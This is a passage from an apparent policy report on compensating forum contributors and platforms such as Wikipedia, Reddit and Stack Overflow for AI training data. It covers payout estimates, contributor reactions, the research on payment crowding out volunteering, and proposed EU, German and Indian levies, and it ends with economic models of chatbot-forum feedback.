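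The approximations become less reliable as models grow more complex. When Vincent and colleagues compared influence estimates with the results of retraining, the correlation was 0.93 for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, but only 0.24 for a small neural network. For the network's 50 most influential examples, it was 0.79. The estimates might therefore be good enough to identify the most valuable answers, but they would be a poor basis for paying a typical contributor.

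*Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses such estimates to set prices for whole datasets. A buyer will pay up to the value a dataset adds to its model or the money left in its budget, whichever is lower. The seller sets the price at whichever buyer's limit gives the highest total profit. In simulated markets for training data on mathematics, medicine and physical reasoning, buyers who used the estimates got better models for their money.

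Zhang and colleagues also conclude that buyers gain in the long run by paying the full price. That result depends on the assumption that underpaid sellers become less likely to return. This is reasonable for the annotators they have in mind, who make datasets for a living. But forum contributors have always written without pay, so the model can't predict whether paying them would keep them writing.

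Even a perfect estimate of each person's influence could produce a division that people dislike. Vincent and colleagues simulated dividends on ten datasets and measured inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0 when everyone gets the same to 100 when one person gets everything. Some ways of converting influence into money gave values around 80, about twice the value for US incomes. Where one person could write many reviews, paying a fixed amount per review was also very unequal because a few people wrote most of them. In a dataset about incomes, one formula paid the median man 2.5 times as much as the median woman. Other formulas gave nearly equal shares, so the choice of formula can matter more than the underlying measurements.

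Payments are easier to divide when an AI product retrieves pages, because the firm can record each page the product fetches and pay a fee each time. Contributors would still depend on the firm's records, and the forum would have to divide the fee among everyone who wrote on the page.

### What each person would receive

Wikimedia Enterprise had revenue of $8.3 million in the year to June 2025. About 250,000 people edit Wikimedia's projects in a given month. Split among that many people, the revenue would come to about $33 each for the year, and the profit of nearly $3.9 million would come to less than $16 each. More people than that would have a claim, because many edit in one month and not the next. If a million people edited during the year, each person's share of the revenue would be $8.30.

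Reddit's "other revenue", which includes its data sales, was about $166 million over the four quarters to September 2026. That is $1.27 a year for each of its 130 million daily users. Many of those users only read. If one in ten wrote something and only they were paid, each would receive about $12.70. Paying about two-thirds of a cent per post or comment instead would give $6.40 a year to someone who had written a thousand.

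| Division | Money shared | Each person's yearly share |
|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia, among 250,000 editors | $8.3 million revenue | $33 |
| Wikimedia, among 250,000 editors | $3.9 million profit | $16 |
| Wikimedia, among 10,000 selected editors | $8.3 million revenue | $830 |
| Reddit, among all daily users | $166 million at most | $1.27 |
| Reddit, per thousand posts or comments | $166 million at most | $6.40 |

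These are upper limits, since no platform would give away all its licence revenue and keep nothing to run the service. Stack Overflow has said that more than 25 million users wrote its posts. Even its revenue from all sources, about $115 million, would come to only about $4.60 for each of them.

Payments this small are expensive to make. Contributors use pseudonyms, live in almost every country and may have lost access to old accounts. A platform would have to verify their identities, collect tax information and pay transfer fees, and these costs could use up most of a $6 payment. Many contributors would also rather stay anonymous than claim the money.

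A platform could pay fewer people more, as the 10,000-editor example shows, but then it would have to choose them, and the others might wonder why they were left out. It could also spend the money collectively, on better editing software or staff who deal with spam. Vincent and colleagues note that collective spending avoids having to value each contribution. It may also do more good for Wikipedia, because $8.3 million can pay for a team of engineers, while a $33 payment probably wouldn't persuade anyone to start editing.

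### How contributors react when AI firms use their work

The best evidence that AI training itself can discourage contributors comes from photographers. Unsplash, a website where people share photographs for free, released a dataset of 25,000 images for AI developers in the summer of 2020. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with others on the site. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release. Afterwards, the affected photographers uploaded roughly 40% fewer new images than the others and were somewhat more likely to leave.

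Esade, the business school of one of the researchers, also reports in *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* that professionals and people with more images in the dataset reacted more strongly. The fall in uploads grew after August 2022, when image generators became widely available. The photographers did not post more on Instagram, so they apparently did not move their work there. Over three years, the variety of new images on Unsplash fell by around 4%.

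Affected photographers were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a subscription service that pays photographers and bars the use of their images for AI training. Some may have joined for the money and others to keep their images out of AI training. The study can't separate the two motives because Unsplash+ offered both benefits, and Unsplash offered the photographers in the dataset neither payment nor a way to opt out.

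The experiment can't show that forum contributors would react as strongly. Photographers often share free pictures to attract paying clients, and an image generator competes directly with that business. Someone who explains a printer fault on Reddit usually doesn't sell that kind of advice. Unsplash also released a particular set of images, so individual photographers could more easily see that AI developers had theirs. AI firms have copied almost all of Stack Overflow, which leaves researchers no unaffected group of contributors for comparison. Still, the result undermines the assumption that people will keep contributing regardless of how companies use their work.

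Stack Overflow's users expressed their views more openly. The company's May 2024 announcement of its deal with OpenAI received 1,065 more downvotes than upvotes on its discussion site. Some users defaced their answers, and the site suspended at least one of them for it. Others changed their usernames to protest messages. Around then, moderators restored earlier versions of posts much more often.

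Scholtz and colleagues read 81 influential responses to four of the company's announcements about AI, all by users with more than 1,000 reputation points. Of the responses that discussed compensation, 99% were negative, as were 98% of those that discussed credit. One comment, "We are literally curating Google's data set for free", had a net score of 107.

That is good evidence of what angered committed users but weak evidence of how many people felt that way. Satisfied people rarely write long replies to a company's announcement, and users with that many points are only about 9% of the active population. Scholtz and colleagues don't conclude whether the deals caused people to leave. Posting was already falling quickly as people moved to chatbots, so only a very large boycott would be noticeable. Anger about unpaid work also doesn't prove that payment would resolve it. Some users wanted credit,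 some wanted to be consulted, and some didn't want AI firms to have their answers at any price.

Contributors gained little by defacing their answers. Stack Overflow keeps every earlier version, so moderators could easily undo the damage. AI firms could also have downloaded the originals from the public archive years before.

### Whether payment weakens the wish to volunteer

Paying volunteers can make them less willing to do the work for its own sake, which economists call crowding out. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined the results of 128 experiments on this effect. In a typical experiment, people work on an interesting puzzle, and only some of them expect a reward. The experimenter then leaves the room and watches whether they keep playing when no reward is offered. People who had expected a reward for working on the puzzle, finishing it or doing it well played less afterwards, by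 between 0.28 and 0.40 standard deviations. Praise increased later play by 0.33 standard deviations.

Unexpected rewards, and rewards that didn't depend on doing the task, had no significant effect on interest. On a forum, a fixed sum for each new answer resembles the rewards that reduced interest, while an unannounced payment for old posts does not. An equal annual dividend falls in between, since people would come to expect it but wouldn't have to write more to receive it. So it seems unlikely to discourage people, but it also gives them little incentive to write.

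Other psychologists disputed how general the effect is. Eisenberger, Pierce and Cameron replied in the same journal that rewards can increase interest when people earn them by meeting a clear standard. Cameron and colleagues later accepted that tangible, expected rewards can reduce interest in enjoyable tasks when the rewards are only loosely tied to performance. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) reviewed 40 years of research and found that people's own interest better predicted the quality of their work, while incentives better predicted the quantity.

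The experiments also measure what people do after the rewards stop, which matters because AI licences run for only a few years. A forum that used licence income to pay its contributors could lose both the money and some of its former volunteers when the contract ended. If a platform could keep paying indefinitely, the loss of unpaid enthusiasm might not matter, provided that the payments brought in more work than they discouraged.

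Small payments may be worse than none. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) sent Israeli high-school students door to door to collect for charity. Pairs who received nothing collected about 239 shekels on average. Those promised 1% of what they collected brought in about 154, and those promised 10% about 219. The offer of a trivial sum seems to have made the students see the task as a badly paid job rather than a good deed. Reddit's two-thirds of a cent per post is also a trivial sum.

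Evidence from paid question-and-answer sites is more mixed. On Google Answers, which ran from 2002 to 2006, people offered between $2 and $200 for an answer from an approved researcher. Harper and colleagues (2008) posted comparable questions on several sites and found that Google Answers gave better answers than the free sites did, and that higher fees improved them. Jeon, Kim and Chen (2010) re-examined the effect of price and found that a higher fee made an answer more likely but not better. Chen, Ho and Kim (2010) found that higher fees led to longer answers but not better ones, and that researchers with better reputations gave better answers.

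These sites recruited people who expected payment, so they are not evidence of what happens when a volunteer forum starts paying. The evidence on that comes from related cases. Khern-am-nuai and colleagues (2018) studied a retailer that started rewarding customers for product reviews, and found that the reviews became more favourable but lower in quality. On Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, Kuang and colleagues (2019) found that people who began selling live talks also wrote more free answers. The free answers probably advertised the talks, which suggests that payment and volunteering can coexist when the paid work is separate.

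Recognition costs far less than payment and has better evidence behind it. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 22,856 Stack Overflow users, some of whom received an anonymous upvote on a new question. Over the next four weeks, 18.4% of the users who received an upvote answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3% of the others, a relative increase of 12.9%. They were also 6.3% more likely to ask another question. A second upvote had no further effect.

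Part of the gain in answering came from the way Stack Overflow ranks questions. An upvote made a question more visible and so more likely to get an answer, and people who had received help then helped others. That effect was still present after 12 weeks. The trial ended just before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show that upvotes would reverse the decline since then. But it suggests that, instead of dividing licence money among millions of people, a platform could pay a few experts to answer newcomers' questions that would otherwise get no reply, in the hope that more newcomers would stay.

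### Posts written for money

Payment can also attract people who care only about the reward. In 2018, the question-and-answer site Quora began paying invited users for questions that brought in advertising revenue, and many regular users complained about floods of trivial and near-identical questions. In 2020, the hosting company DigitalOcean offered a T-shirt to anyone who submitted four changes to open-source software projects during October. Volunteer maintainers had to reject so many worthless submissions that the company limited the offer to projects that opted in.

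Paying contributors according to votes leads people to buy and sell votes. Steemit, a blogging site launched in 2016, pays authors in cryptocurrency based on readers' votes. Li and Palanisamy (2019) found that more than 16% of Steemit's currency transfers went to accounts they suspected of being vote-selling bots. Some Stack Overflow users cheat to gain reputation points even though the points can't be exchanged for cash, and the temptation would grow if they could.

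Chatbots make the problem worse because they can produce plausible answers at almost no cost. A person has no reason to write a Reddit comment for two-thirds of a cent, but someone whose program writes comments for less than that could profit by posting millions. AI firms would then be paying for text that AI had written, which is worth less to them than the human answers they want.

Open-source projects have already had this experience with rewards much larger than a cent. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In January 2026, he stopped paying for reports of security flaws because his small team was spending too much time on AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist.

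A forum could reduce such abuse by paying only for answers that have stood for a year and that several established members have approved. Most spam would fail that test. However, the established members would have to do the checking, and the extra work could drive away the volunteers a forum most needs.

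## Levies and statutory licences

Most forums are too small to sell a data licence, and contributors paid individually would earn only a few dollars a year. Governments could instead make every AI firm pay, mainly through a levy or a statutory licence, and decide by law who receives the money. A levy is a compulsory charge whose proceeds go to rightholders or to a fund. A statutory licence lets anyone use works without asking permission, for a fee set under law. Many proposals combine the two, letting AI firms train on whatever they can lawfully access in return for a levy.

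Governments, companies and nonprofits have proposed several levies and statutory licences, none of which is yet law. Each proposal must specify who pays, how to calculate the charge, who collects it, who receives the money, and whether an author can still refuse.

### What firms would pay on

| Basis of the charge | What the law would measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales of AI products in the country | Some firms give AI answers away and earn money from advertising |
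| Computing power | Chips and hours used to train a model | Much training happens abroad, and a model may never earn anything |
| Training data | The works or text a firm copied | Regulators need to know what is in each dataset |
| Output | The text, music or pictures a model generates | Someone has to decide which output counts |

Revenue is the simplest basis for a levy because companies already report it. But it works poorly for Google's AI Overviews, since these summaries are free and bring in no sales of their own. A levy on AI subscription sales would not cover the product that Reddit and Wikipedia blame for much of their lost traffic, unless the law assigned it a notional value.

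Most proposals would pay rightholders through collecting societies, such as Germany's GEMA for music and VG Wort for text. An author signs a contract with the society and reports her works. The society sets a tariff, collects the money, deducts its costs and divides the rest under rules its members adopt.

This system suits professional authors much better than forum contributors. VG Wort pays people for writing online, but it has long required a text to have at least 1,800 characters, roughly 300 words, and about 1,500 visits a year. Most Reddit comments would be too short. The author or publisher counts visits by placing an invisible pixel on the page, which Reddit users can't do. They would also have to give the society their real names and bank details.

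### The levy on tape recorders

Rightholders faced a similar problem when people began copying music at home. GEMA wanted German shops to record the identity of everyone who bought a tape recorder, but the Federal Court of Justice rejected that demand in 1964. The next year parliament permitted private copying and made manufacturers of recorders pay up to 5% of the sale price. In 1985 it added a charge on blank tapes. Since 2001, EU law has required countries that allow private copying to ensure fair compensation for rightholders, and most do so through a levy on devices or storage media.

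A collecting society can't know what each buyer recorded, so it divides the levy using indirect evidence such as radio playlists, sales and surveys. Robert Staats, an executive board member of VG Wort, wants to treat AI in the same way. In his slides in Initiative Urheberrecht's *KI* (2025), he proposes a flat payment for any kind of work that AI firms are likely to train on. An author would not have to prove that her text contributed to a particular answer. Businesses that operate AI systems would owe the money, and only collecting societies could claim it.

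The comparison with tape recorders has limits. Millions of people copied tapes at home, whereas a few companies assemble most AI training datasets and could keep records of what they copied. Home tapers mostly recorded commercial music, so radio playlists were a reasonable guide to what they copied. Collecting societies have no comparable guide to which of Reddit's 26 billion posts and comments influenced a model.

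A levy can also become obsolete. In 1992, the United States imposed a royalty on digital audio recorders and blank media. In 1999, an appeals court held that the law did not cover a portable MP3 player, and music copying moved to devices not subject to the royalty. A charge on AI firms' revenue would cover new products more easily than one on a particular kind of chip or model.

### Open Future's European fund

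The most detailed plan that would pay forums as well as authors is *Sharing the Value of AI training*, published on 10 November 2026 by Open Future, a European think tank on the digital commons. It argues that licences work mainly between the largest AI firms and the largest rightholders, and proposes a single payment to replace individual bargaining over public content.

1. A company owes the payment when it commercially supplies access, on the EU market, to a model trained on publicly available content. Where it is based and where it trained the model make no difference.
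2. It pays a percentage of its EU revenue from supplying that access into one European fund.
3. In return, rightholders lose the EU opt-out for training on publicly available content.
4. The larger part of the fund goes to creators and rightholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers.
5. A fixed share goes to "stewards" of public content, including libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects.

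Researchers and developers who release open-source models would owe nothing until someone sold access to the model. The scheme would not cover content behind a paywall or another access control, and its owners could still license it. The scheme would also not cover retrieval, so a platform could still charge for access to new posts.

Wikipedia would almost certainly qualify for the stewards' share. Reddit probably would not, since it is a listed company whose content is not openly licensed. Stack Overflow is a harder case, because its posts are openly licensed but a commercial investment group owns the site. Open Future's June 2025 white paper, *Beyond AI and copyright*, had used a broader term, including "open content platforms" among the beneficiaries.

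Contributors might have their own claim through the collecting societies. The Creative Commons licence waives royalties only as far as the law allows, and contributors could not waive the right to payment that Open Future proposes, so a Stack Overflow contributor could be entitled to payment. She would still need a society willing to represent her and a way to prove that the username was hers.

Open Future's scheme would also have drawbacks for forums. A site owner who objected to training could no longer rely on robots.txt and would have to put posts behind an access control. A model-railway forum could do that only by hiding its threads from people who might join. Reddit would lose part of what it sells, because AI firms would no longer need Reddit users' permission to train on public posts. Reddit might still object to how a firm collected them.

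### Germany's charge on competing output

The German government wants to charge AI providers for what their systems generate and keep the opt-out in place. It set out this position in its response to the European Commission's copyright consultation. The government has not yet published the response, but the news agency dpa reported on it on 27 November 2026. According to KIberblick's *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (2026), providers of generative AI would pay when their systems produce text, music or video that competes with human work, even if no existing work is recognisable in the output.

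Under the proposal, rightholders who let AI firms train on their works free of charge would receive levy money through collecting societies. Those who object would get nothing from the levy but could negotiate their own licences. The government also wants to make objections simpler and easier to verify.

Justice minister Stefanie Hubig had outlined the idea on 9 November. German collecting societies, including Staats in 2025, had already backed something similar, and GEMA told a Bundestag committee in February 2026 that any payment scheme should cover output. KIberblick notes that the societies would manage the new income and deduct their costs from it, though it found no proof that the government took the idea from them. heise's *Countries Want Royalties for AI* reports that Germany's federal states are pursuing their own payment right in a planned media treaty.

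Several legal scholars support a levy for authors. Katharina de la Durantaye told the Bundestag that collecting societies should distribute the proceeds so that some of the profit from generative AI returns to artists. Senftleben (2026), in *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative*, looks for ways to give creative workers a basic payment. Geiger (2025), in *Towards a statutory remuneration right for GenAI training for commercial purposes*, would tie payment to commercial training.

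For programming forums, much depends on how the law defines "competes". A chatbot's explanation of a Python error competes with a Stack Overflow answer in the ordinary sense, since the programmer reads one instead of the other. KIberblick considers it unclear whether code would count under the proposal. If the law recognised only competition with paid creative work, AI firms would owe nothing for the chatbot answers that have taken away most of Stack Overflow's questions.

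The two tracks would also leave contributors dependent on their platform. If Reddit blocked AI training crawlers, its users might count as having objected, although none of them made that choice. They would then lose the levy, while Reddit negotiated the licence and kept the fee. The reported proposal doesn't specify whose objection would count when one party owns the text and another controls the website.

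### Funds that give no one a personal claim

Mistral, the French AI company, called for a European content levy in the *Financial Times* in the first half of 2026. It wants companies that sell AI models in Europe, including itself, to pay a share of their revenue into a fund for new content and the cultural sector. Mistral probably sees an advantage in a levy that also covers American rivals, which can train in the United States beyond the reach of European copyright. Online forums would benefit only if the fund's managers counted users' answers to everyday technical questions as culture.

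In its October submission to the Commission, Creative Commons proposed a levy for a "general open information ecosystem fund" but no remuneration right, so people could not demand payment when an AI firm used their posts. This fits the organisation's licences, which people choose because they want others to reuse their work without paying. The fund could support projects that keep information open, and Wikipedia would be an obvious candidate. The submission is a short list of points and sets no rate, tax base or test for which projects qualify.

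Neither fund would need to identify pseudonymous contributors. But forums would have to trust the funds' managers, and a forum that was refused a grant would have no legal right to one.

### India's mandatory licence

In December 2025, India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper that goes further than any of the European plans in removing the right to refuse. Under the proposal, AI firms could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, and rightholders could not opt out. Firms would pay royalties once they earned money from their models. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and a new central body would collect the royalties and pass them on through collecting societies.

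Paul Keller, Open Future's policy director, welcomes the link to revenue in Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* but criticises how the money would be distributed, because only registered rightholders would receive any and the paper offers nothing to the wider information commons. A contributor who answered 500 questions under a pseudonym would have to register as an author to be paid, and Wikipedia would receive nothing for hosting the articles.

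The scheme was still a proposal when Keller wrote in 2026. India's Parliament would have to amend the copyright law before any AI firm owed a royalty. Nasscom, the country's main technology industry association, opposed the plan and asked for a data-mining exception with an opt-out, as in the EU. Researchers at the University of Southampton have suggested a compulsory licence for the United Kingdom, together with a trust and audits of companies' training data.

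| Proposal | What firms pay on | Can a rightholder refuse? | Likely result for forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Future | EU revenue from supplying models | Only by restricting access to the content | A share for Wikipedia, uncertain for commercial forums |
| Germany | Output that competes with human work | Yes, but without a share of the levy | Money only for contributors who join a collecting society |
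| Mistral | Revenue from AI models in Europe | Not for public web content | Depends on what counts as culture |
| Creative Commons | Not specified | The levy itself would not change this | Grants for open projects, no individual payments |
| India | Revenue from AI models | No | Money only for registered rightholders |

### A worked example

Suppose AI firms earn €20 billion a year from customers in the EU and pay a levy of 2%. The levy raises €400 million. If collecting and distributing the money costs 10%, €360 million is left. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of the market or of any proposed rate.

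The forums' share depends on how the law divides that €360 million. It could divide the money in proportion to the amount of text each source contributed to training. AI firms rarely publish this information now, but EleutherAI did for the Pile, its 2020 training dataset. Stack Exchange supplied about 32 of the Pile's 825 gibibytes and English Wikipedia about 6, or 4.7% together. If that proportion applied to the whole levy, the two would receive about €17 million.

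EleutherAI also repeated some of the better sources, so training on the Pile used them more than once. With those repeats, Stack Exchange and Wikipedia made up about 6.7% of the text, worth €24 million. Counting every repeat, instead of counting each post once, would therefore raise the forums' income by over 40%.

Suppose instead that the money is allocated by amount of text but only registered authors can collect it. If forum contributors had registered 1% of their text and all other authors had registered all of theirs, the forum contributors would receive about €180,000 in total. The rest of the money allocated to their posts would go to other people.

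| Distribution rule | Forums' share of €360 million |
|---|---|
| By amount of text, registered authors only | €0.18 million |
| By amount of text, paid to the platform | €17 million |
| By amount of text including repeats, paid to the platform | €24 million |
| A quarter to stewards, a third of it to open knowledge projects | €30 million |
| Everything to an open information fund, a tenth of it to forums | €36 million |

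Doubling the levy's rate would double every figure in the table, while changing the distribution rule can multiply the forums' share by 200. Charging only for competing output would reduce all the amounts. If a quarter of AI revenue came from such output, the registered forum writers would share about €44,000.

The rule for dividing the money also determines which sites gain. If it is divided by amount of text, Stack Exchange would earn about €14 million and Wikipedia less than €3 million, because Stack Exchange had far more text in the Pile. A stewards' fund could reverse that result by paying Wikipedia and excluding Stack Exchange as an investor-owned company. The €30 million for open knowledge projects would be more than three times what Wikimedia Enterprise earned from its customers in the year to June 2025.

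AI products would work just as well under a levy, so it would help participation only through how the recipients spent the money. Even if firms passed the whole 2% on to customers, a €20 monthly subscription would rise by 40 cents, which would bring almost no one back to Stack Overflow. A forum could use its share to support its volunteers, but it would receive nothing if the levy went only to registered authors.

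### The European reform process

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI with 460 votes in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *On the necessity of assessing the EU copyright legal framework* (2026). The resolution asks the Commission to propose a law but isn't one itself. The report behind it, led by the German member Axel Voss, calls for fair remuneration and an opt-out register run by the EU's intellectual property office, according to IPPT's *EU-Report and motion on copyright and generative AI* (2026). Euronews' *EU Parliament urges new rules to protect creative works from AI training* (2026) adds that the register would list every copyrighted work used in training.

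IP and Legal Filings' *European Parliament Rejects Flat-Rate AI Training Licenses* emphasises that the committee behind Parliament's report rejected broad flat-rate licences and wanted detailed records and more individual payment. Open Future's plan would let AI firms train on all public content in exchange for a percentage of their revenue, which is close to what the committee rejected. Germany's plan keeps individual licences and the opt-out, so it should meet less resistance in Parliament.

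Eight countries (Austria, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain) raised fair remuneration for AI use with the EU's culture ministers on 12 May. Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration for AI* reports that ministers debated whether the 2019 copyright directive was still adequate. *AI and Copyright* (Szczepanski, 2026) notes that France's culture minister did not attend. GESAC (2026), which represents Europe's authors' societies, welcomed the discussion. The Commission issued its call for evidence on 13 May and followed it with the autumn consultation.

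By 17 November, Germany and ten other countries were urging the Commission to propose legislation, according to Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026). Three days later the group had grown to Germany and 14 others, now including France and Poland (Hesse, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2026). Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026), drawing on the news agency AFP, counted thirteen countries in early December. These governments agree that creators should be paid and that AI firms should keep lawful access to protected works. Joining Germany's call did not commit them to its charge on output, which became public a week later.

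The Commission's work programme schedules a package for the second quarter of 2027 that affects copyright. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it. The 2019 directive took more than two and a half years to pass, and governments had another two to write it into national law. A levy that took as long would start in about 2031, and forums that are losing contributors now would receive nothing from it before then.

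### Firms that train abroad

Copyright is territorial, so US law governs a company's copying of German forum posts onto servers in Oregon, even if the company sells the model in Berlin. According to Conventus Law, GEMA's Munich claim against OpenAI over lyrics the models had memorised did not cover the preparatory copying, because that took place in the United States. Hubig cites another Munich case, against the music generator Suno, in which the court applied US law to training in the United States.

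A European charge on the act of training would therefore give companies a reason to train elsewhere. Germany attaches the payment to generating content in the EU, and Open Future to supplying the model commercially there, wherever the model came from. Drexl (2025), a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, also wants to apply the law of the market where people use AI. He doubts that using AI in a country already counts as communicating the older works to the public there, so lawmakers would probably need to create a new right.

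Enforcement is harder against a company with no office or assets in Europe. When the news agency dts asked how Germany would collect from Chinese providers, a justice ministry spokesman left the question open and referred to the coming EU consultations, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Urheberrecht*. Open Future's rule might cover some of this use indirectly, because a European cloud company that sold access to a freely downloadable Chinese model would be the supplier. Businesses that ran the model on their own computers would still pay nothing.

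The United States may treat the levy as a tax on its companies, since most of the largest payers would be American. President Trump has threatened tariffs against countries with digital services taxes, and Canada dropped its tax in 2025 after he broke off trade talks. Applying the same percentage to Mistral, a French company, as to OpenAI would answer the claim that the levy discriminates against American firms, but it might not prevent a trade dispute.

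### Cost to smaller developers

A percentage of revenue is easier for a small company to pay than a large fixed fee. At 2%, a start-up with €5 million in European sales would owe €100,000, and a university laboratory with no sales would owe nothing. Mistral's support suggests that at least one European developer prefers a predictable charge to the current uncertainty.

A tax on revenue applies whether or not a company makes a profit, and start-ups often lose money for years. Lawmakers could exempt the first few million euros of sales and lose little income, because the largest firms would pay most of the tax. The German government warns that new rules could make foundation models, the general-purpose models behind many AI products, more expensive or harder to get in Europe.

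A levy could also remove some burdens on developers. *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026) lists opt-out compliance and legal uncertainty among the burdens on open-source developers. Open Future's plan would spare them from checking millions of opt-outs on public pages. Germany's plan would keep opt-outs, so developers would still have to check them, and they would also have to prove that they had respected EU copyright.

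### Paying for what copyright leaves free

Critics object that a levy would charge AI firms for material anyone may use, since the firms train on facts, old books and openly licensed text as well as protected works. Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, makes a related argument about the government's coalition agreement, which promises payment for works "necessarily used" to develop generative AI. It says this wording can't support a charge on training with large parts of the web, because no single work in a copy of Common Crawl was necessary when only the whole collection mattered.

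Bitkom has a good case against paying each author for her own contribution, but its reasoning is weaker against a common fund. If the collection as a whole was necessary, the law could charge for its use without valuing each post. The payment would support the places where people produce public knowledge, much as a road charge funds maintenance without compensating whoever first cleared the route.

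That justification has a legal drawback in the EU. Governments can pass copyright rules by qualified majority, but tax measures generally need all 27 member states to agree. A charge looks more like a tax if it has little to do with protected works and pays recipients who hold no rights in them. Open Future bases its scheme on copyright and market-access law, which may help it avoid a national veto but also directs most of the money to rightholders.

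### Losing the right to refuse

Authors who don't want AI firms to use their work at any price would lose most under a statutory licence. Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of German authors' and performers' organisations, cites the constitutional protection of property and wants firms to ask permission before training. It also wants firms to pay for output, so authors would have both a veto and compensation.

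Supporters of a levy reply that large AI companies won't volunteer for strict rules. The Dutch language model project GPT-NL trains only with permission and shares income with publishers that supply data. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* describes this as a levy "by contract", and argues that it can't raise much money because large commercial developers would never join. A compulsory scheme can include them, but authors have to give up their right to refuse in exchange for a right to payment.

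Forum contributors would usually give up less than novelists, since most have already licensed commercial reuse of their posts to the public or to the platform. The loss would be greater on a small support forum for people with an illness, where members may care more about privacy than money. An exemption for such communities, or a rule that let them refuse training while keeping their pages public, would serve them better than a share of the fund.

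### Who controls the money

Organised rightholders are likely to receive more than their share of the money, because they know how to claim it. Under EU rules, collecting societies can treat money as impossible to distribute if they can't find its owner within about three years. Their members then generally decide how to use it. If AI firms paid for millions of pseudonymous posts through these societies, much of the money could end up under the control of professional writers and publishers who did not write the posts.

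Publishers and authors have fought over such shares before. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a Belgian system that gave publishers half of the compensation for photocopying without requiring them to pass any benefit to authors. Drexl wants an AI payment to benefit authors and not the "copyright industry", which he notes is itself replacing creative work with AI. Open Future's guaranteed share for authors and performers responds to that concern, but Open Future does not specify how large any share should be.

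The interests of forums and authors can also conflict. *Open Future advocates a radical idea* (2025), by the picture agency trade association CEPIC, reports that Keller's earlier proposal for publicly funded AI met limited enthusiasm at a Brussels panel. Photographers and publishers don't receive the money that goes to Wikipedia or a public AI project. Photographers also have associations in Brussels, unlike the people who answer questions on hobby forums.

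Lawmakers could protect forums by setting the stewards' share in law and giving volunteer communities seats on the body that distributes the money. Collective spending has some precedent in Europe. In 2013 the Court of Justice allowed Austria to direct half of its private-copying money to social and cultural institutions, provided that these benefited the people entitled to compensation. A fund for Wikipedia would need a wider justification, because it would serve readers and unpaid editors as well as the authors whose works AI firms had copied.

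## Economic models of restriction, payment and exchange

Blocks, licences and levies change the incentives of AI firms, platforms and volunteers, but few of these remedies have run long enough for anyone to observe the results. Economists and computer scientists have tried to predict the results with mathematical models, most of which start from the same feedback loop. People ask a chatbot instead of a forum, so they post less. AI firms then have less new text for training, and their later models are worse at answering questions about new subjects. Users are left with a worse chatbot as well as a less active forum.

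Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, describes a broader version of the loop, proposed by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar. In their version, people who learn something for their own purposes also add a little to what everyone knows. If AI agents do the learning for them, the common stock of knowledge can shrink so far that a more accurate AI leaves people worse off. Kallel thinks this outcome can be avoided.

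### Why the loop might not collapse

Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, concluded that it probably won't. His model imagines a site like Stack Overflow, where one contributor at a time sees a question and decides whether to answer it. Answering costs her C, the difficulty everyone faces, plus a personal cost that varies from one contributor to the next. She gains u, the reputation or satisfaction of having answered, and αV, the benefit she gets from the answer being public. She would also get αV if someone else answered later, so she is tempted to wait. She answers if her personal cost is below ĉ, the level at which answering and waiting are equally good:

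αV + u − (C + ĉ) = δ × F ÷ [1 − (1 − F)δ] × αV

F is the chance that the next contributor would answer, and δ is the value of a benefit one period later relative to the same benefit now.

If a free chatbot answers every question below a certain cost, only harder questions reach the forum. The next person is then less likely to answer, so waiting becomes less attractive and contributors take on harder questions than before. Suppose αV is 6, u and C are both 3, δ is 0.9, and personal costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10.

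| Chatbot answers questions costing up to | People answer questions costing up to | Chance that a contributor answers a question she sees |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 2.09 | 21% |
| 1 | 2.53 | 15% |
| 3 | 3.69 | 7% |
| 5 | 5.18 | 2% |
| 7 | Nobody answers | 0% |

The range of questions that get an answer from a person or a chatbot widens in every row, which is why Gans is optimistic. But the chance that a contributor answers falls in every row, as it must in his model, because people accept harder questions only when they expect less help from others. People therefore answer harder questions, but less often. Stack Overflow has changed in much the same way, with advanced questions making up a rising share of a shrinking total.

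In Gans's model, users are better off when nobody answers questions, because the chatbot can already handle everything that people would have answered. This is true only while the questions stay the same. Gans assumes that the chatbot never goes out of date and that no new programming languages appear.

Gans names several conditions under which the loop could still do harm. A forum funded by advertising might lose so much revenue that it can't cover its fixed costs. Contributors might get less out of answering because fewer people vote on their answers or because they resent supplying commercial AI firms for free. Popular programming languages might attract ever more questions and better AI, while rare ones lose both. The drop in questions on Stack Overflow and its users' complaints about unpaid work make at least the first two conditions realistic.

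If an AI firm pays for each answer, every contributor becomes more willing to answer, but she also expects the others to be more willing. This makes waiting more attractive and partly offsets the effect of the payment. With the numbers above and a chatbot that handles questions with costs up to 1, raising the reward for answering by 1 raises the cost of the hardest question people will answer by only 0.56.

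### A chatbot that users can't leave

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every driver's journey longer, because each driver's best route depends on where the others drive. In *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2024) found a similar effect for chatbots. In their model, a chatbot is most useful just after training and then becomes outdated, while a forum is more useful the more people use it.

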